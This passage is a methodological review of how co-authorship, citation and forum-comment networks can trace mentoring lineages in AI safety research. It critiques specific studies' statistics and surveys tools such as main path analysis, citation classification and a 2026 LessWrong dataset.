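The team also drew a network of the 363 institutions. When a paper has authors from two institutions, the edge between those institutions gets a weight of ln(1 + *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each. Five authors from each institution give a weight of ln 26, or 3.26, while nine from one and one from the other give ln 10, or 2.30. The formula is based on the assumption that collaboration is stronger when more people from both institutions take part.

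Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities held most of the top places by eigenvector centrality, which scores an institution highly if its partners also score highly. The researchers concluded that the big laboratories are comparatively insular.

This is plausible, since a laboratory's in-house papers add to its output but create no edges with other institutions. But a laboratory could also rank low because its partners are small organisations with few links of their own. The share of each laboratory's papers with an outside author would measure insularity more directly.

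The universities' high position is also open to doubt. A reader of the study pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, so a university may get credit for work done in a fellowship. The team replied that fellows might also list their graduate programme as their affiliation, and said they would check how often either happens.

The study reports an assortativity of 0.087 for the institutions. Assortativity compares the share of edges that join nodes of the same type with the share expected from random mixing:

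assortativity = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The assortativity coefficient is 1 if every edge joins two nodes of the same type and 0 if types mix at random. If random mixing would put 45% of the edges between institutions of the same type, a coefficient of 0.087 would mean that the actual share was about 50%.

The team describe dense clusters of similar institutions, linked by ties between different types. They take the low figure, 0.087, as support for the view that collaboration across institutions holds the field together. They call AI safety a trading zone, where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge and resources but keep their independence. But papers written inside one institution add no edges to this network, so the figure excludes the most insular work. When institutions do collaborate, they choose partners of their own type only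 slightly more often than chance would predict.

The team has also not yet compared AI safety with another field, so the same pattern might appear in any area of machine learning with large companies in it. It plans to add a comparison, and team member Anna Thieser mentioned blockchain research, AI capabilities research and another area of computer science as candidates. She thought capabilities research would make the richest comparison but would do less to show whether AI safety is unusual.

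### Do people with several affiliations hold the field together?

In the Columbia study, fewer than 10% of authors had several affiliations across the papers in the corpus, yet they made up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. The team conclude that a small group of people who often move between universities and industry keeps the network connected.

The two percentages seem inconsistent. If the group above the 75th percentile is a quarter of the 1,815 authors, it has about 454 people, and 60% of them, or 272, have several affiliations. But if under 10% of all authors have several affiliations, there are at most 181 such people. Both percentages can be right only if the group above the 75th percentile has no more than about 302 people, or 17% of the authors.

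This can happen when many people have the same score. An author with only one paper has a betweenness of zero under either weighting. The author's co-authors are all on that paper, so they are already linked to one another and no shortest path needs to go through the author. If more than three-quarters of the authors score zero, the 75th percentile is zero, and anyone with a score above zero is in the top group. That is probably what happened here, and if so, everyone in the top group has at least two papers.

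People with one paper also have little chance to show several affiliations. They might list two employers on it, but they can't show a move between employers. More papers therefore raise both betweenness and the chance of a second listed affiliation, even if affiliations have no effect on who connects the field.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of the 1,815 authors have two or more papers, and that 170 of these 300 are the only authors with several affiliations. The 170 are 9% of all authors but 57% of the 300 who could have any betweenness. If affiliation made no difference to betweenness, they would still make up about 57% of the top group, close to the 60% that the study reports.

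A fair comparison would therefore include only authors with two or more papers, and ideally would compare people with the same number. The team say their result holds whichever percentile they use as the threshold, but this doesn't solve the problem, because authors above a higher threshold will tend to have even more papers. Anyone could run the fairer comparison, since the team have published their list of papers.

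The claim may well still hold, because someone who leaves a university for a company usually has co-authors in both, and those co-authors may have no other connection. The team also found that most people with several affiliations had moved in mid-career, and that fewer were graduate students who left academia after their first publications. This helps in tracing lineages, because a student who takes a supervisor's problems into a company extends the supervisor's lineage there, while an established researcher who moves is more likely to bring their own. But a canon of well-known papers will miss many students, so the real balance could be different.

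### The case for more papers, and for citations

Several readers thought 200 papers were too few. One noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that adding those listed by fellowship programmes and similar organisations would give 400 to 500, many of them missing from the corpus. The team agreed that a larger, less selective corpus would be an important check and planned to try one eventually. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the results in such a fragmented field.

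Another reader asked why they had not used citations. Thieser replied that citation counts are hard to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field, and that people may cite a paper to approve of it or to criticize it, whereas co-authors publicly state that they worked together. She added that they were studying collaboration, not measuring influence. This is a reasonable choice for their question, but a research lineage involves both collaboration and influence.

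*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, seems to continue this work. Its title closely matches the title of a 2025 talk by Gil Eyal and Thieser in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series*, so the paper is probably by the same team. The abstract repeats the claim that people with hybrid credentials connect universities and companies, and the researchers still chose the corpus purposively.

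### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller divided people by subject instead of employer to find out whether researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They used a much larger corpus of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, with 20,690 authors in total.

They scored each paper by counting the terms in its title and abstract that matched their safety and ethics lists. Three safety terms and one ethics term, for example, gave a score of 3/4. They labelled a paper as safety if it scored 1, ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. They then combined the scores of each author's papers to label the author in the same way. To avoid a very sparse network, they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors: 1,233 in safety, 1,003 in ethics and 2,328 mixed.

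Some authors are probably classified as mixed because of a single word. According to the preprint's appendix, Roytburg and Miller put "misinformation" and "transparency" on the ethics list and "interpretability" and "honesty" on the safety list. Someone who has written nine papers on deceptive models and one that also mentions misinformation would count as mixed.

The main measure was homophily, the share of edges that join people of the same kind, which was 83.1% overall. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their edges with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers.

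The paper doesn't explain how the mixed authors, who are 51% of the network, enter these figures, but simple arithmetic gives a good idea. Let *x* be the number of edges between safety and ethics. If 73.5% of safety edges stay within safety, there are 0.735/0.265, or 2.77, safety–safety edges for every cross-group edge. In the same way, there are 0.682/0.318, or 2.14, ethics–ethics edges. If there are no other kinds of edge, overall homophily is

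(2.77*x* + 2.14*x*) / (2.77*x* + 2.14*x* + *x*) = 4.91/5.91 = 83.1%

The match is exact to one decimal place. The same sum also reproduces, to within rounding, the figures that Roytburg and Miller report after removing well-connected authors. So every edge they counted was apparently safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, with no separate category for mixed authors.

The analysis must have assigned mixed authors to one side, presumably the side with more of their keywords, instead of leaving them out. Purely safety authors have only purely safety papers and purely ethics authors have only purely ethics papers, so no one in the first group can have written a paper with anyone in the second. If the network had contained only pure authors, homophily would have been 100%. The cross-group edges it does contain must therefore involve mixed authors.

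Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. If this reconstruction is right, the figure also includes many people who have used terms from both lists, so it overstates the division between the fields.

The three percentages imply that about 47% of the edges are within safety, 36% within ethics and 17% between them. Random mixing would put about 51% of edges within a group, so the assortativity is about 0.66, compared with 0.087 for institutions in the Columbia study. The two studies used different corpora and different kinds of node, but they suggest that AI safety researchers readily work with people at other kinds of institution and much less readily with people in AI ethics.

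### What would these figures be by chance?

A homophily of 83.1% means little unless we know how much would occur by chance. A null model estimates this by randomising part of the network and measuring homophily again. Roytburg and Miller used two null models and generated 1,000 random networks with each.

The label-shuffling model keeps every edge in place and reassigns the safety and ethics labels at random. Suppose that M, B and C in the invented network work on safety and A and S work on ethics. Four of the five edges join people in the same field, so homophily is 80%. There are ten ways to choose which two people get the ethics label, and the average homophily across them is 40%. Only the original arrangement reaches 80%, so random labeling would produce homophily that high one time in ten.

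**Rewiring the edges.** This model keeps the labels and each person's number of co-authors, but changes who works with whom. For example, replacing A–S and B–C with A–B and C–S lowers homophily from 80% to 40% and breaks the triangle of B, C and M. In a real network, rewiring breaks up the tightly connected groups that long author lists create, so the result can look quite unlike anything a set of papers could produce.

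The observed homophily was far higher than in either null model (*p* ≪ 0.01), but neither model accounts for how authors were labeled. The labels come from the same papers that create the edges, so two people who write together will tend to get the same label even if they don't prefer to work with people in their own field.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and every author writes three papers and gets the label of the majority. If two people share one paper and it is about safety, each gets the safety label unless their other two papers are both about ethics, so each has a 3/4 chance of getting it. The probability that they have the same label is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%, compared with about 50% if the labels were shuffled. Homophily would therefore look significantly high in a large network of this kind, even though nobody had chosen a co-author by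 subject.

A better null model would shuffle the subjects among the papers, keep the author lists, and recompute each author's label. Any homophily above the level this produces couldn't come from the labelling. The figure would probably still be high, since 83.1% is well above 62.5%, but people who share most of their papers would match more often than in the example. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so this is easy to test.

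### Do a few people connect the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these paths. They concluded that communication between the fields depends on a small elite and is extremely fragile.

The null models make this much less striking:

| Safety–ethics shortest paths that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Edges rewired |
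|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the labels are random, the top 1% of authors are on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have so many co-authors that they connect almost any two groups. With the real labels, the share is 5.1 percentage points higher, a statistically significant but small difference. For the top 5%, the difference is 1.7 points. Roytburg and Miller released the published version in July 2026. Its abstract attributes over 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the results give this figure for 5% of authors.

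The evidence for fragility is weaker still. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to 0.0% in the real network, but it also fell to 0.0% in both null models, most likely because everyone in the top 1% had been removed. They nevertheless wrote that connectivity fell far faster than in the null models. The real network was no more fragile than the random ones on the top 5%'s share either, which fell by 37 points after 200 removals, compared with 39 points under shuffled labels and 59 under rewiring.

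Removing the best-connected authors did raise homophily, from 83.1% to 90.7% after 400 removals. This is better evidence that well-connected people have a disproportionate share of the ties between safety and ethics. Many of them may be senior researchers who supervise students in both fields, but someone with many papers also has more opportunities to collaborate with the other field.

A path of at most five edges connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. This suggests that the two groups are further apart than they would be by chance, although the way authors were labeled could explain some of the difference.

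In the preprint's appendix, Roytburg and Miller report that five edges or fewer connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. A random ethics researcher was less likely to reach another ethics researcher within that distance than to reach someone in safety. Much of the distance between the fields comes from ethics researchers being loosely connected to each other. The gap between the fields is clearer at three edges, where the figures were 4.1% within safety, 2.3% within ethics and 1.8% between the two. At seven edges, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group was no longer statistically significant.

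Researchers who are far apart in a co-authorship network can still share concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the text of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They found clear differences, such as the ethics papers' attention to injustice and existing harms, but also substantial overlap in concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This gives some support to Roytburg and Miller's view that the barriers are more social than intellectual.

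### The people with one paper

Roytburg and Miller excluded authors with only one paper, which removed 16,126 of the 20,690 authors (78%). This was technically justified because an author with one paper always has the same label as that paper, which would automatically raise homophily. They acknowledged that their conclusions may be less representative of newcomers.

Many of the people a lineage map is meant to identify are newcomers. This network omits a fellow whose project led to one conference paper, even if they have also published several preprints, because the corpus covers only conferences. Their mentor usually has more papers and is likely to be included.

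The same filter leaves only A, M and C in the invented record. B has just one paper, P2, so the true link between M and B disappears, and the highest possible recall falls from 3/4 to 1/2. C also wrote only one paper with M, but stays in the network because of P4, a solo paper that adds no edge.

The Columbia team's network includes authors with only one paper, but they all have a betweenness of zero. To keep the picture readable, the team labeled only authors at or above the 75th percentile. Someone looking for mentees would do better to start from the full list of edges and count how many first-time authors each established author has written with.

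## Can citations show where an idea came from?

C wrote P4 alone, so it added no edge to the invented co-authorship network. But P4 cites P1 and P2, which M helped to write, so a citation network links C to M.

### Direct citation, co-citation and coupling

Direct citations are the arrows of a citation network, and the four invented papers have three: P3→P1, P4→P1 and P4→P2.

Co-citation links two documents that a later one cites together. P4 cites both P1 and P2, so P1 and P2 have a co-citation link with a weight of 1. Each new paper that cites both will add 1 to that weight. Bibliographic coupling links two documents that cite the same source. P3 and P4 both cite P1, so they are coupled, even though neither cites the other and they share no authors.

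Coupling is more useful than co-citation for finding newcomers, because a new paper's coupling links depend only on its own reference list and exist as soon as it comes out. Co-citation links form only after other people cite the paper, so P3 and P4 have none.

To trace people, the analyst has to turn citations between papers into links between authors. P3, by A and S, cites P1, by A and M. Excluding A's self-citation, this gives A→M, S→M and S→A. P4 gives C→A, C→B and C→M. If the analyst assumes that every arrow runs from a mentee to a mentor, two of these six links are right, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. Adding the forum post F, which links to P2, would raise precision to 3/8 and recall to 3/4. Co-authorship also had a recall of 3/4 and a higher precision, 3/5, but only because we assumed that the analyst guessed every direction correctly.

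The data behind the false links are accurate. S→M records a real intellectual debt because S used M's work, but M never supervised S.

### How many clusters are there?

Analysts often divide a citation network into clusters with community detection algorithms, many of which try to maximise a score called modularity:

modularity = sum over all clusters of [share of edges inside the cluster − γ × (share of edge ends in the cluster)²]

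The squared term is roughly the share of edges that would fall inside the cluster by chance. The analyst chooses the resolution, γ, which is usually 1.

The same formula works for any undirected network, including the invented co-authorship network. Its five edges have ten ends. B, C and M have three edges among themselves and seven of the ends, which gives 3/5 − (7/10)² = 0.11. A and S have one edge between them and three of the ends, which gives 1/5 − (3/10)² = 0.11. Adding these gives the division a modularity of 0.22, compared with 0 for putting everyone in one cluster.

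A large network can be divided in too many ways to try them all. The Leiden algorithm starts with each node in its own cluster and moves nodes to neighbouring clusters when this raises the score. It then refines the clusters, sometimes splitting them into smaller, well-connected groups. It merges each group into a single node and repeats the process until the score stops improving. Different runs can give slightly different clusters because some of the steps are random.

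The resolution has a much larger effect. These are the best divisions of the invented network at four settings:

| Resolution | Clusters | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | everyone together |
| 1 | 2 | B, C, M / A, S |
| 2 | 3 | B, C / M / A, S |
| 3 | 4 | A, S / B / C / M |

The network is the same each time, so the number of clusters depends partly on the resolution the analyst chooses. At a resolution of 2, M is in a cluster alone, separate from all the fellows M supervised.

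The algorithm can also merge small groups into larger ones. Suppose two mentors' groups have 20 edge ends each and a single edge between them. In a network with *m* edges, about 20 × 20/(2*m*) edges would fall between the groups by chance. If *m* is more than 200, this is less than one, so at a resolution of 1 the algorithm gets a higher score by merging the groups. With 10,000 edges, the analyst would have to raise the resolution above 50 to keep them separate. A map with a few big clusters is therefore no evidence that the field lacks small groups around particular mentors.

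### Finding the most travelled route

Main path analysis is a method for finding the chain of citations that best represents how a field developed. Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian proposed it in 1989, and *Order in Innovation* (2023) notes that it was first applied to the research that led to the discovery of DNA's structure. Hummon and Doreian suggested three ways to weight the citation links. In *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis*, Batagelj added a closely related one, the search path count, which is now among the most popular.

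Take six new papers, numbered from oldest to newest. Papers 2 and 3 cite paper 1. Paper 4 cites papers 2 and 3, paper 5 cites paper 3, and paper 6 cites papers 4 and 5. If we turn the arrows round so that they run from older papers to newer ones, three routes lead from paper 1 to paper 6:

- 1→2→4→6
- 1→3→4→6
- 1→3→5→6

The count for a link is the number of routes that use it. We find it by multiplying the number of routes from paper 1 to the start of the link by the number of routes from the end of the link to paper 6.

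| Link | Routes to its start | Routes from its end | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1→3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2→4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3→4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3→5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4→6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5→6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The counts along the three routes add up to 4, 5 and 4, so the main path is 1→3→4→6. Multiplying saves a lot of work in larger networks. If 30 papers each cited all the earlier ones, there would be more than 268 million routes from the first to the last.

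Some versions build the path one step at a time, always taking the link with the highest count. Here, that method would go from paper 1 to paper 3 and then reach a tie between papers 4 and 5, which it couldn't break because it doesn't look ahead to the link from 4 to 6, which has a higher count. Batagelj tried both methods on papers about self-organizing maps, a type of neural network. The two paths started the same but later diverged.

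The result can also depend on a single reference. If the database is missing paper 4's citation of paper 3, the main path no longer exists, and the other two routes tie. This is a risk in alignment research because OpenAlex drops citations to forum posts and anything else it doesn't index.

Main path analysis also requires a network without loops, but papers can cite each other when their authors revise them online. Batagelj found 11 such pairs in the self-organizing map literature and merged each pair into one node. An analyst can instead add an imaginary preprint for each paper in a loop and have the papers cite one another's preprints. Alignment researchers revise their preprints too, so an analyst should check for loops before counting routes.

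*Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) tested the method on artificial networks and more than twenty real ones, and concluded that a single path is too narrow because many papers outside it are about as important as those on it. It recommends keeping every paper that lies on one of the longest routes, a set that is also easier to calculate. In the example, all three routes have three links, so this would keep all six papers. The difference matters if, say, paper 1's author supervised paper 5's author, because the main path leaves out paper 5.

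Price and Evans also argue that nobody can prove the method finds the real path of innovation, since citations don't capture all the social and institutional influences on research. Many studies report that the method works, but Price and Evans point out that researchers are less likely to publish failures. Mentoring is one of the social influences that citations can miss, so a main path is at best a guide to which papers to ask about.

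### CSET's clusters of AI safety research

The best-known citation maps of AI safety describe topics. The CSET report *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used the centre's Map of Science, which grouped research papers by their citations, to look for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research aims to stop systems failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. In reward learning, a system learns what its goal should be, often from people.

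Toner and Acharya started with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of those and dropped any cluster where less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters.

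| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The figures for reward learning are doubtful. The estimated share of relevant papers in one of its clusters is 81% in the main text but 56% in the appendix, a gap larger than the stated 10-point margin of error.

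Starting from clusters brings in related papers that a keyword search would miss because they use different words. But the clusters grouped papers more by technical subject than by motive. The reward learning clusters were mostly about robots, and Toner and Acharya thought that much of this work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users. Two works much closer to the alignment community, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, were in a ninth cluster, which did not qualify for the main analysis because fewer than half of its papers were about AI.

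Andrew Ng co-wrote two of the three most cited works on reward learning, one with Stuart Russell in 2000 and the other with Pieter Abbeel in 2004. The dates are equally consistent with a line of influence from Russell to Ng to Abbeel and with the three simply being colleagues.

The eight clusters no longer exist in their original form because CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, before the study came out. Toner and Acharya could only list the most similar new cluster for each old one. This would be a serious problem for anyone who treated a cluster as a school of researchers, since a school would still exist after the map was rebuilt.

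### The current Map of Science

ETO now runs the map. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the map has nearly 92,000 clusters, grouped using both citations and similarities in the text. ETO introduced a new set of clusters in December 2025. Users can filter for AI safety, but a cluster passes the filter even if only 10% of its recent articles are on the subject.

ETO warns that the map isn't built for finding individual authors. Users can't search for a person, and the only authors they can see in a cluster are those with the most articles in it over the past five years. The map also shows the literature at a single point in time, so users can't trace a field's lineage by following how clusters split or merged.

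ETO's newest counts of AI safety articles, in its Research Almanac, cover 2019 to 2024. The country figures imply a total of about 55,000 articles, of which 21% had authors at American organisations and 12% had authors at Chinese organisations. ETO's earlier *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and 30% of those safety articles had American authors. The first edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted 30,000 for 2017 to 2022, and 40% of them had American authors.

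The American share has therefore almost halved over three editions. Some of this decline is probably real, since Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and American output by 66%. But ETO mentions in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* that its data on authors' affiliations had recently become more accurate, so the editions aren't strictly comparable.

There doesn't seem to be a citation network of alignment papers from 2025 or 2026 that links individual researchers. Roytburg and Miller analysed individuals but linked them by co-authorship. The Columbia team did the same, and avoided citations partly because people also cite papers they disagree with.

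### What a citation may mean

Authors may cite a paper because it supplied their main idea, but they also cite papers out of politeness, to satisfy a reviewer, or because others do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer some evidence that references can be superficial. They had a language model judge how each of their safety and ethics papers treated the other field. Only 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers referred to the other field. About 85% of those that did still fell into the study's "disengagement" category, usually because they mentioned the other field only in passing. Of the ethics papers that referred to safety, 5.5% rejected its framing outright, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that referred to ethics.

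These figures cover references of any kind to the other field, including mentions in the text, and the classification was difficult. Agreement between the researchers and the model was modest at first (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. References within a field are also probably more substantial than references between the two fields. Still, a citation network would use the same arrow whether a paper mentions another in passing, attacks it or builds on its ideas.

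Well-known foundational work causes the opposite problem, because authors gradually stop citing it. Once a method is in textbooks, a paper may use it without a reference or cite a recent survey instead. The network then doesn't link the paper to the method's original source, although that source may have influenced it more than any work in its reference list. Forum posts can be missing from the network from the start, because some authors cite them formally while others only link to them in the text or mention the idea.

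### Sorting citations by purpose

One remedy is to classify each citation by what the surrounding text says about it. The largest recent attempt is *Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers just over a million AI papers. A language model read the introduction and methods of each citing paper and gave each reference one of seven labels:

| Label | What the citing paper does with the earlier method | Counts as lineage? |
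|---|---|---|
| Extends | adds a capability or component | yes |
| Improves | makes part of it work better | yes |
| Replaces | swaps an essential part for a different mechanism | yes |
| Adapts | moves it to a new domain or task | yes |
| Uses component | borrows it as a secondary module | no |
| Compares | tests against it | no |
| Background | mentions it as context | no |

For every label except background, the model also had to copy supporting quotations from the paper, and a program deleted the link if the quotations did not match the text. The result has 9.4 million links.

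In the invented record, suppose P3 extends P1, P4 extends P2, and P4 cites P1 only as background. Dropping the background citation removes the false link between C and A. Precision rises from 1/3 to 2/5, and recall stays at 1/2. The improvement is small because the remaining false links come from papers with several authors, where a citation doesn't show whose idea it was.

Wu and colleagues compared their graph with 30 survey papers' accounts of how methods developed. The graph contained 91% of the methods in the surveys. For 90% of the links between methods in the surveys, it had a path in the right direction, and 92% of those paths had the right meaning. These results are encouraging, but the test was easier because a path could pass through other methods, and surveys concentrate on famous methods. The researchers also instructed the model to choose a stronger label than "background" in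 borderline cases, which could exaggerate how much papers build on one another, although later checks were meant to remove mistakes.

Classifying citations can't reveal an influence that the author never cited. Wu and colleagues could not extract the relation "inspired by" from citations, because authors tend to express it in the narrative of their work, so they had to add those links by hand. Their graph also follows methods, whereas a mentor may pass on a problem or an assumption. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to capturing this, since its labels for earlier papers include problem formulations and inspiration from other fields. But it also uses a language model to write its accounts of how authors arrived at their ideas, and those accounts may be plausible but wrong.

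Researchers disagree on which citations show descent. *LINEAGE* (2026) links a paper to the earlier methods it uses as baselines in its experiments, and has 164,948 such links between 67,502 papers. Wu and colleagues exclude these comparisons. Their choice seems better for tracing mentors because a baseline is often a competitor's method. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) is more specific. It uses a language model to extract each earlier contribution that a new one depends on, with its source and a short explanation of why it was needed. An analyst could check those explanations against what a mentor is known to work on.

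### Comparing papers of the same age and topic

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so raw counts favour senior researchers. Time normalisation divides a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same year and field. If a 2020 paper has 60 citations and the average is 40, it scores 1.5. A 2025 paper with 12 citations scores 3 if the average is 4. ETO's map uses a percentile within each field and year for the same purpose.

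In ETO's figures, American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 have an average of 48 citations and Indian ones have 13. Age explains part of this gap, because Indian output grew by 1,481% over the period and most of India's articles are much newer. But a large gap remains when ETO counts the most cited 10% of articles from each year, which removes most of the advantage of age. About 14% of the American articles are in this group, compared with about 4% of the Indian ones.

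A claim about a particular mentor needs a closer comparison. Suppose that 6 of the 30 references in a fellow's paper (20%) are to the mentor's work. This would mean little if the mentor had written much of the literature on the topic. The analyst can check by comparing the paper with others on the same topic from the same year, written by people with no connection to the mentor. If about 20% of the references in those papers are also to the mentor's work, the fellow's citations are no evidence of particular influence. If the share is 5%, the fellow cites the mentor four times as often as expected.

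Papers that the mentor did not co-write, like P3 and P4, are the best ones to use, because the mentor may have added the references in co-written papers. The fellow's earlier papers are also useful, because someone who cited the mentor heavily before the fellowship may have applied because they admired the work. In that case, the citations show influence that began before any supervision.

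## What do forum posts and comments add?

A paper may appear months after the work behind it, and its reference list contains little of the argument along the way. In alignment, some of that argument takes place publicly on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team also runs. The Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* invites any thought a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. The forums therefore contain early versions of ideas, other people's objections and the authors' replies, all with exact dates.

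The dates of forum posts matter because a claim of lineage depends on the order of events. Suppose B's fellowship with M began on 1 June, but on 10 March B had already posted about the problem that P2 addresses. B was therefore working on the problem before M became B's mentor, though B may have found it in something M wrote. P2's publication date would not show that B started before the fellowship.

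The forums can also include people who have no papers. Dovetail, a fellowship in agent foundations, encourages its fellows to write LessWrong posts about their projects. If D's programme had done the same, D might have left a public record.

Newcomers are easier to find on LessWrong than on the Alignment Forum. In 2021 only about 50 to 100 members could post on the Alignment Forum without review, and working professionally on alignment was not enough to qualify for membership. Everyone else could submit a post for review, or publish it on LessWrong and hope a member would promote it.

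### Three networks from one forum

| Network | What an edge records | What it can show about a lineage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between posts | One post links to another | The later author knew the earlier post and may have used it | Ideas passed on in conversation |
| Comments | One person commented on another's post | The two discussed a piece of work | Advice given in private |
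| Shared authorship | Two people wrote a post together | They worked together | Who was the mentor, and every post with one author |

In the invented record, B wrote the post F alone, so F adds nothing to a co-authorship network. This will often happen, since Kirchner and colleagues found that forum posts have few authors. But F links to P2, which M co-wrote, and a co-authorship network doesn't include that link. B and M were already connected as co-authors. F also shows that B returned to the work alone, which is some evidence that B continued working on M's problem.

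An analyst who counts only links between posts would miss this, because P2 is a paper. To include it, the analyst has to extract the web addresses from each post and match them to papers. *AI discourse analyzed* did only the extraction, for LessWrong, Substack, Twitter and the EA Forum (the forum of the effective altruism movement), to rank the sites people linked to most.

Suppose that D gave B feedback in a public comment under F, while M discussed F with B in their weekly meeting. The comment network has one edge, D→B. This is the first network to include D, but D is only B's friend, so precision and recall are both 0.

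Analysts can build comment networks in several ways. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, built two. One linked agents that took part in the same discussions, and the other used arrows to show who commented on whom. Only a network with arrows can show reciprocity, the share of links that are returned. Reciprocity wouldn't identify a mentor, though, because mentors and mentees may comment on each other's posts equally often.

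Koltsova, Koltsov and Nikolenko (2015) used posts as nodes instead, and linked two posts if the same person had commented on both. They studied 17,386 posts by leading bloggers on LiveJournal, with over 520,000 comments. The network had about 4.5 million edges, only 3% of the possible pairs, and a minority of active commenters who were not among the leading bloggers kept it connected. On an alignment forum, too, the people who connect separate discussions may be keen readers who have never supervised anyone.

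### Which posts do people link to?

No one seems to have published a network study of the Alignment Forum itself. The closest thing is *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, in which a member of the LessWrong team counted links using the site's database. According to *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, this was a one-time analysis from late 2023, and the site has no live version.

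The count ranks posts from 2022 by the total karma (the score from readers' votes) of the posts that link to them. "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" came first, with 158 links and a total of 12,484. "Simulators" had 127 links but came fourth, behind a post with 73, because the posts linking to "Simulators" had less karma on average.

Links to one's own posts distort the list. One reader commented on the count that their own posts would probably all disappear from it if self-links were excluded. The post's author replied that a popular follow-up is still a useful sign of the original post's value, even if the same person wrote both. That may be true, but tracing a lineage requires links between different people. The accompanying spreadsheet counts links by other authors separately. Twelve parts of Steven Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AGI safety had 247 links, of which only 56 came from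 other people. By contrast, only 2 of the 159 links to "AGI Ruin" were self-links.

Lists of open problems may be the most useful posts for tracing lineages, though some databases of papers exclude them. Twenty posts linked to Neel Nanda's introduction to 200 open problems in interpretability, ten of them by other authors. An analyst could read those ten to see who had taken up one of the problems, then check whether Nanda had supervised those people.

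### The 2026 LessWrong dataset

Anyone can now build such networks from a public dataset of 45,933 LessWrong posts and 906,338 comments, downloaded between 6 and 9 May 2026. It has the full text of each post, so an analyst can extract the links. It also records the author and time of nearly every post and comment, and which comment each reply answers. The reply data is valuable because, as *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains, querying the forums directly for all of one user's replies to another is difficult or impossible.

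Comments are very unevenly distributed. The mean is 19.7 comments per post, but the median is 4, and 26% of posts have none. One thread has 2,001. Of the 22,139 people who commented, the five most prolific wrote 6.4% of all comments. If every comment gets the same weight, the resulting map will mostly reflect a few prolific commenters and long threads.

The dataset leaves out drafts, unlisted posts and "shortform", the brief notes where a user may first try out an idea. It includes vote totals but not voters' names, so it can't show that a mentor approved of a post without commenting. LessWrong's own reading interface can supply the names of people who reacted to a comment, which comes a little closer to showing such approval. Neither source includes private discussion.

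The dataset also has no subject tags and no marker for posts on the Alignment Forum. It covers everything on LessWrong, including 2,095 event announcements, so the analyst has to decide which posts concern alignment.

The dataset records when each post first appeared but has only the May 2026 version of its text. If B added the link to P2 a year after publishing F, the link would seem a year older than it is. Scores are also from May 2026, so they can't show how readers first received an old post.

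### Ranking authors by comments

PageRank, which Google made famous by using it to rank web pages, scores the nodes of a network whose edges have a direction. On a forum, it models a reader who starts with a random person, picks one of that person's comments at random, and moves to the author of the post it was on. The reader repeats this indefinitely, but each step has some chance, often set to 15%, of being a jump to a random person instead, so that the reader doesn't get stuck in a small group. A person's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on them. It is high if many people comment on their posts, especially people with a high PageRank themselves.

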